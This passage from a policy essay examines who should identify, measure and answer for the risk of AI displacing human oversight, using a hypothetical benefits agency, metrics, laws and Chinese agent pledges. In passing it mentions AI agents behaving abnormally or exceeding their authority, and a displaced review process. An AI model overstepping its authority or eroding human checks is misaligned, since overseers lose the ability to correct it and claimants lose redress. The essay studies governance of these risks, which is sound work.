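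Kulveit and colleagues propose measures on a much larger scale. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Measures for culture could include the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI. For the state, they suggest the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of how well people can still follow it unaided. They leave open which institution should collect the figures. Statistical offices could plausibly handle the economic ones, but developers and platforms hold much of the data on culture and corporate decisions.

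Zeng Yi, who chairs the World Internet Conference's AI committee, told Guangming Online (2026) that governments should provide safety infrastructure as a public service, help companies find hazards and warn them in time. He also wants countries to notify each other of incidents, so that they don't each have to suffer the same accident to learn from it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a policy dialogue in summer 2026 generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond governments' AI safety institutes.

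Governments often lack both the data and the money to measure AI risk. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers would tame artificial intelligence") reports that neither American federal law nor the White House Accord requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents. The main American testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the centre's budget comes to about $250,000 for each. In China, Delo adds, many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models. Developers could pay for the measuring through a levy, as large platforms do under the Digital Services Act.

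Even with enough money, the public body would have to guess where the dangerous level lies, leave a safety margin and adjust the threshold as it learned more. Companies and agencies would also learn to game the measures. For example, a reviewer whose manager watches the overrule rate can raise it by reversing a few decisions at random. Publishing a figure doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. One remedy is a rule that takes effect automatically, such as compulsory review in every agency once the national share of unreviewed claims passes 40%.

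### Limits on AI in key social roles

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) proposed strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. The proposal first circulated in October 2023 and was later published in *Science*. They warned that AI systems would not need to plot for influence if people handed it over. Companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose out to competitors that did.

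The researchers wanted governments to be able to license and halt the development of exceptionally capable future AI systems, and to be ready to "restrict their autonomy in key societal roles" until adequate protections existed. They doubted that governments could quickly gain enough expertise to test these systems reliably, so they put the burden of proof on developers. A developer would have to make a structured case that its plans keep the risk within limits that governments set, and would be liable if its claims later proved false.

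The rules for frontier models that followed in the EU, California and New York require assessments, reports and published policies, but they don't reserve any social role for people. Lawmakers have instead restricted AI in particular jobs. Since January 2025, California health insurers have not been allowed to deny care as medically unnecessary based on an algorithm alone, and a qualified clinician must decide. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. These laws apply whatever the system's capabilities. That approach suits the benefits agency better than the original proposal does, because the agency's assistant could displace the people who check it without being exceptionally capable.

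EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. By that reasoning, an agency couldn't avoid the restriction by having a caseworker approve every automated refusal without reading it.

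In China, officials and companies have accepted in general terms that AI should stay under human control. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), on a meeting held in Shanghai in July, says that agents must have clearly defined decision-making authority and that AI must always remain under human control. In November, twenty Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a voluntary pact, described in Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). They promise that users will keep final control over important matters and that automatic cut-outs will stop agents that behave abnormally. The promise of final control covers only users, so it leaves out people affected by an agent that someone else uses, such as a claimant whose benefits it decides. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong outlet, reports that the city's government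 will soon try out agents on standardised internal work under strict supervision. Starting with internal work keeps the first mistakes away from the public.

Kulveit and colleagues would go further than any of these measures. Besides human oversight of critical decisions, they suggest limits on AI autonomy in some fields, restrictions on AI systems that own assets or trade in markets, and taxes on AI revenue. Only governments could impose these limits and taxes. Researchers and developers could work on the AI delegates and on making AI outputs easier to understand, but Kulveit and colleagues don't give either group a definite duty to do so.

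A legislature could require people at the benefits agency to decide every claim, or it could protect their ability to do so at a much lower cost. Suppose the agency handles 200,000 claims a year and caseworkers must decide a random 5%, or 10,000, without seeing the assistant's answer. A caseworker who decides ten claims a day for 220 working days decides 2,200 a year, so the rule would require about five caseworkers. The agency could compare their decisions with the assistant's, and the appeals office could consult them. But they could not take over if the assistant failed, because deciding every claim would take about 91 caseworkers. The legislature would have to decide whether the agency should only be able to check the assistant or also be able to work without it, which would cost much more.

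A rule that reserves decisions for people can also preserve their mistakes. Caseworkers erred often before any agency bought an AI assistant, and a claimant may prefer a quick, accurate machine to a slow, tired official. The agency must also pay for the staff, so a legislature that once cut the review team to save money could repeal the rule for the same reason.

### The five jobs compared

The table shows who would do each job in the benefits case. The payment column covers the cost of watching and reducing the risk. Under liability, it also includes compensation.

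| Arrangement | Who identifies the risk | Who measures it | Who sets the acceptable level | Who pays | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility follows control | Developer, agency and legislature, each for its own part | Each of them, from its own records | Laws and contracts for each part, and nobody for the total | Each of them, for its own part | Whoever controlled the part that failed |
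| Mandatory assessment | The developer, using categories of harm written into law | The developer, with an auditor to check | The developer at first, and the regulator if it disagrees | The developer | The developer, for a poor assessment or weak measures |
| Liability and insurance | Claimants after the harm, insurers before it | Courts and insurers | Courts, by asking what was reasonable | The party at fault and its insurer, with victims or taxpayers above any cap | Whoever a claimant can prove caused the loss |
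| Shared measurement | A public body, from combined figures | Developers and agencies supply data, and the public body tests and publishes it | The public body | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Developers for false figures, and the public body for missing a trend |
| Limits on AI in key roles | The legislature | The agency, by comparing the assistant with its own caseworkers | The legislature | The agency, from public funds | The agency if it breaks the rule, and the legislature if the rule is too weak |
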